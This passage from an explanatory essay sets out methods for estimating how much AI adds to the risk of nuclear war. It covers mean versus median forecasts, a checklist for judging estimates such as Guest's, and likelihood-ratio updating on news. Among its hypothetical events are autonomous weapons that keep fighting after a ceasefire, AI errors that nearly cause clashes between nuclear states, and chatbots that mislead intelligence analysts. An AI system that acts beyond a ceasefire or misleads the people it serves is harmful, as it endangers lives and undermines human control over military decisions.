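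A funder should generally use the mean, because the expected number of wars a project prevents depends on it. The median is better for describing a typical forecaster's view, or for combining many people's forecasts when some are likely to be careless. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI system that matched superforecasters on a standard test, favours the median if individual errors are equally likely to be too high or too low. In the XPT, median forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's. But if the few people with high forecasts know something the others don't, using the median discards that information.

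The mean multiplier can also overstate AI's contribution when the baseline already includes AI. Dividing the 2024 experts' 7.1% by 1.38 attributes 2.0 percentage points to AI. If the total is 7.1% in all three cases, we should divide it by 1, 1.2 and 2.5 and average the results, which attributes only 1.3 points to AI.

The same method can turn the ranges for Guest's four pathways into a range for the total. Suppose the pathways' effects add together, and each effect has a 30% chance of being at the low end of its range, a 40% chance of being in the middle and a 30% chance of being at the high end.

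| Total increase in risk | If all four are low, middle or high together | If they vary independently |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 27% |
| Median | 15% | 26% |
| Middle 80% of outcomes | 4–65% | 9–47% |

The mean is the same in both columns, but the median and the range depend on whether the pathways share causes of error. They probably share some, such as the general pace of AI progress. The mean is close to Guest's 30%, but this is partly coincidence, because the mean would be 19% if the low and high ends each had a 10% chance instead of 30%.

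A reasonable summary is that the four pathways raise the risk by about 30% on average, with a range of roughly 5% to 60%. Kwong and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers the range of individual estimates behind any consensus forecast. They also suggest that people who struggle to state a range ask what would most likely explain an error in their estimate.

### A checklist for other people's estimates

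A reader can spot many faults in an estimate without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. The last column applies the checklist to Guest's post for Rethink Priorities.

| Symptom | Likely problem | Guest's post |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of nuclear war | Readers and forecasters have different events in mind | Has this fault |
| A survey forecast multiplied by AI's relative risk | AI counted twice | Gives no baseline, so readers who add one must take care |
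| No "other" pathway | The total is too low and the listed shares are too high | Has this fault if readers take 30% as AI's whole harmful effect |
| Shares that add up to 100% without a rule for overlaps | Wars with several causes assigned arbitrarily | Has this fault |
| Every pathway raises the risk | A gross increase mistaken for a net one | Leaves out helpful uses, but says so in a note |
| A single number without a range | Unclear whether it is a mean or a median | Has this fault, but warns that the numbers could change |
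| No date for the evidence | Old assumptions about AI | Gives the dates |
| No statement about transformative AI | Two different risks mixed together | States the condition |

The definition of nuclear war and any missing pathways are the first things to check, because either can change the total considerably. The rule for overlaps matters less at this scale, since averaging over every order barely changed Guest's shares.

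### Updating on news

After an alarming event, it is easy to decide that it confirms whatever one already believed. Tetlock and colleagues want rival groups of researchers to commit themselves beforehand. If sceptics give a result a 10% chance and their opponents give it 50%, the result is five times as likely on the opponents' view. This factor is the likelihood ratio, and it determines how much the odds should change:

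odds after the news = odds before × likelihood ratio

An estimator can do the same with a list of possible events. Each illustrative ratio below is the probability of an event if the pathway is at the high end of its range, divided by the event's probability if the pathway is at the low end.

| Event | Pathway | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A state starts keeping warheads on its missiles in peacetime and blames AI-assisted tracking | Second-strike capability | 4 |
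| The United States confirms that a neural network is an essential part of its NC3 | Delegated launch | 1.5 |
| News reports say that an AI error nearly caused a clash between nuclear states | Degraded information | 2 |
| Autonomous weapons keep fighting after a ceasefire | Autonomous weapons | 3 |
| American and Chinese forces clash, with no role for AI | None, but the baseline rises | 1 |

The list should also include the revision to make if an event doesn't happen. In 2022 the median forecaster in the project by Wehsener and colleagues gave a 20% chance that the United States would put a neural network into its NC3 by 2028 and that the public would know by 2038. Suppose an estimator thinks AI in nuclear command raises the risk by 8%, and would raise that figure to 10% on such news. Without the news, the figure should eventually fall to 7.5%, because 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.5 = 8. Someone who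 would raise the estimate on bad news but never lower it has set the current figure too low.

The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 shows how to allow for selective reporting. Suppose AI errors lead to mistaken operations of this kind either five times in 30 years or once in 60 years. Suppose also that officials stop four operations for every one that goes ahead, that 30% of the stopped operations become public, and that each year there is a 10% chance of a false or exaggerated story.

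| Evidence in one year | Chance if errors are frequent | Chance if errors are rare | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A near miss happens | 49% | 6% | 7.5 |
| A near miss happens and becomes public | 18% | 2% | 9 |
| A story appears, accurate or not | 26% | 12% | 2.2 |

Secrecy alone hardly weakens the evidence, because it hides the same fraction of near misses whether errors are frequent or rare. False and exaggerated stories weaken it a lot, because they appear in either case. If frequent and rare errors start out equally likely, a likelihood ratio of 2.2 raises the chance that errors are frequent from 50% to 69%. Frequent errors add 9% to the risk of nuclear war and rare ones add 1%, so the expected increase goes from 5% to 6.5%. Ignoring the false stories would have raised it to about 8%.

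Well-sourced, detailed reporting justifies a larger update. Lillis and Cohen had four sources and many specific details, and if the chance of a false story that detailed were only 2% a year, the likelihood ratio would be about 5. The Straits Times article repeated CNN's account, so it isn't a second piece of evidence and doesn't justify a larger update.

A year without any such story is weak evidence in the other direction, with a ratio of 0.84, so it would take four or five quiet years to cancel out the one report. An estimator should wait before counting a year as quiet, since CNN's report came out months after the incident.

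Some news should barely change the estimate. For example, AI Frontiers quotes a February 2026 New York Post headline about "bloodthirsty AI models", which referred to Payne's wargames. The headline would have been about as likely whether or not any military used such models for nuclear advice, so its likelihood ratio for the risk of nuclear war is close to 1.

### Do the numbers mislead?

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* argues that analysts should not put a number on this risk. Past nuclear wars are too rare to give a frequency, and there is no way to decide between subjective estimates. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and one in two, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in 100.

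The article also warns that estimates can ratchet upwards. Leaders make threats in public but often show restraint in private, so analysts raise their estimates after each threat and never see the reasons to lower them. News about AI has the same bias, because a chatbot's dangerous mistake makes a better story than an error that software prevented. Brookings recommends accepting that nuclear war is possible without giving it a probability, and working to block the ways it could start.

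Acton, who co-wrote the Carnegie study, shared this scepticism until the first year of the war in Ukraine. American policy already depended on unstated assumptions about the chance of nuclear use, and Acton came to think it better to state and test them. Supporting an attempt by Ukraine to retake Crimea could be rational if it carried a 0.01% risk of Russian nuclear use, but the case for it would be much weaker at 10%. A list of possibilities would be the same at either level of risk. Scoblic and Mandel (2022) add that numbers help people set priorities and see where they have gone wrong.

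Kwong and colleagues reply that refusing to forecast would only hide how much experts disagree about escalation. Officials use such numbers anyway. In early 2025 Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, said that even a rise in the chance of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious.

These replies are convincing for a particular crisis, but less so for a 30-year forecast. Acton still doubts the value of estimating the chance of a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia over 50 years, because the most dangerous routes to war are hard to identify in advance and can change. Guest's total has the same weakness, and a precise-looking split could lead a funder to prioritize one pathway over another on almost no evidence.

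The objection applies less to the estimate's smaller parts. For example, an intelligence agency can forecast how often a chatbot will mislead its analysts, check the forecast within a year, and decide whether to keep using the chatbot.
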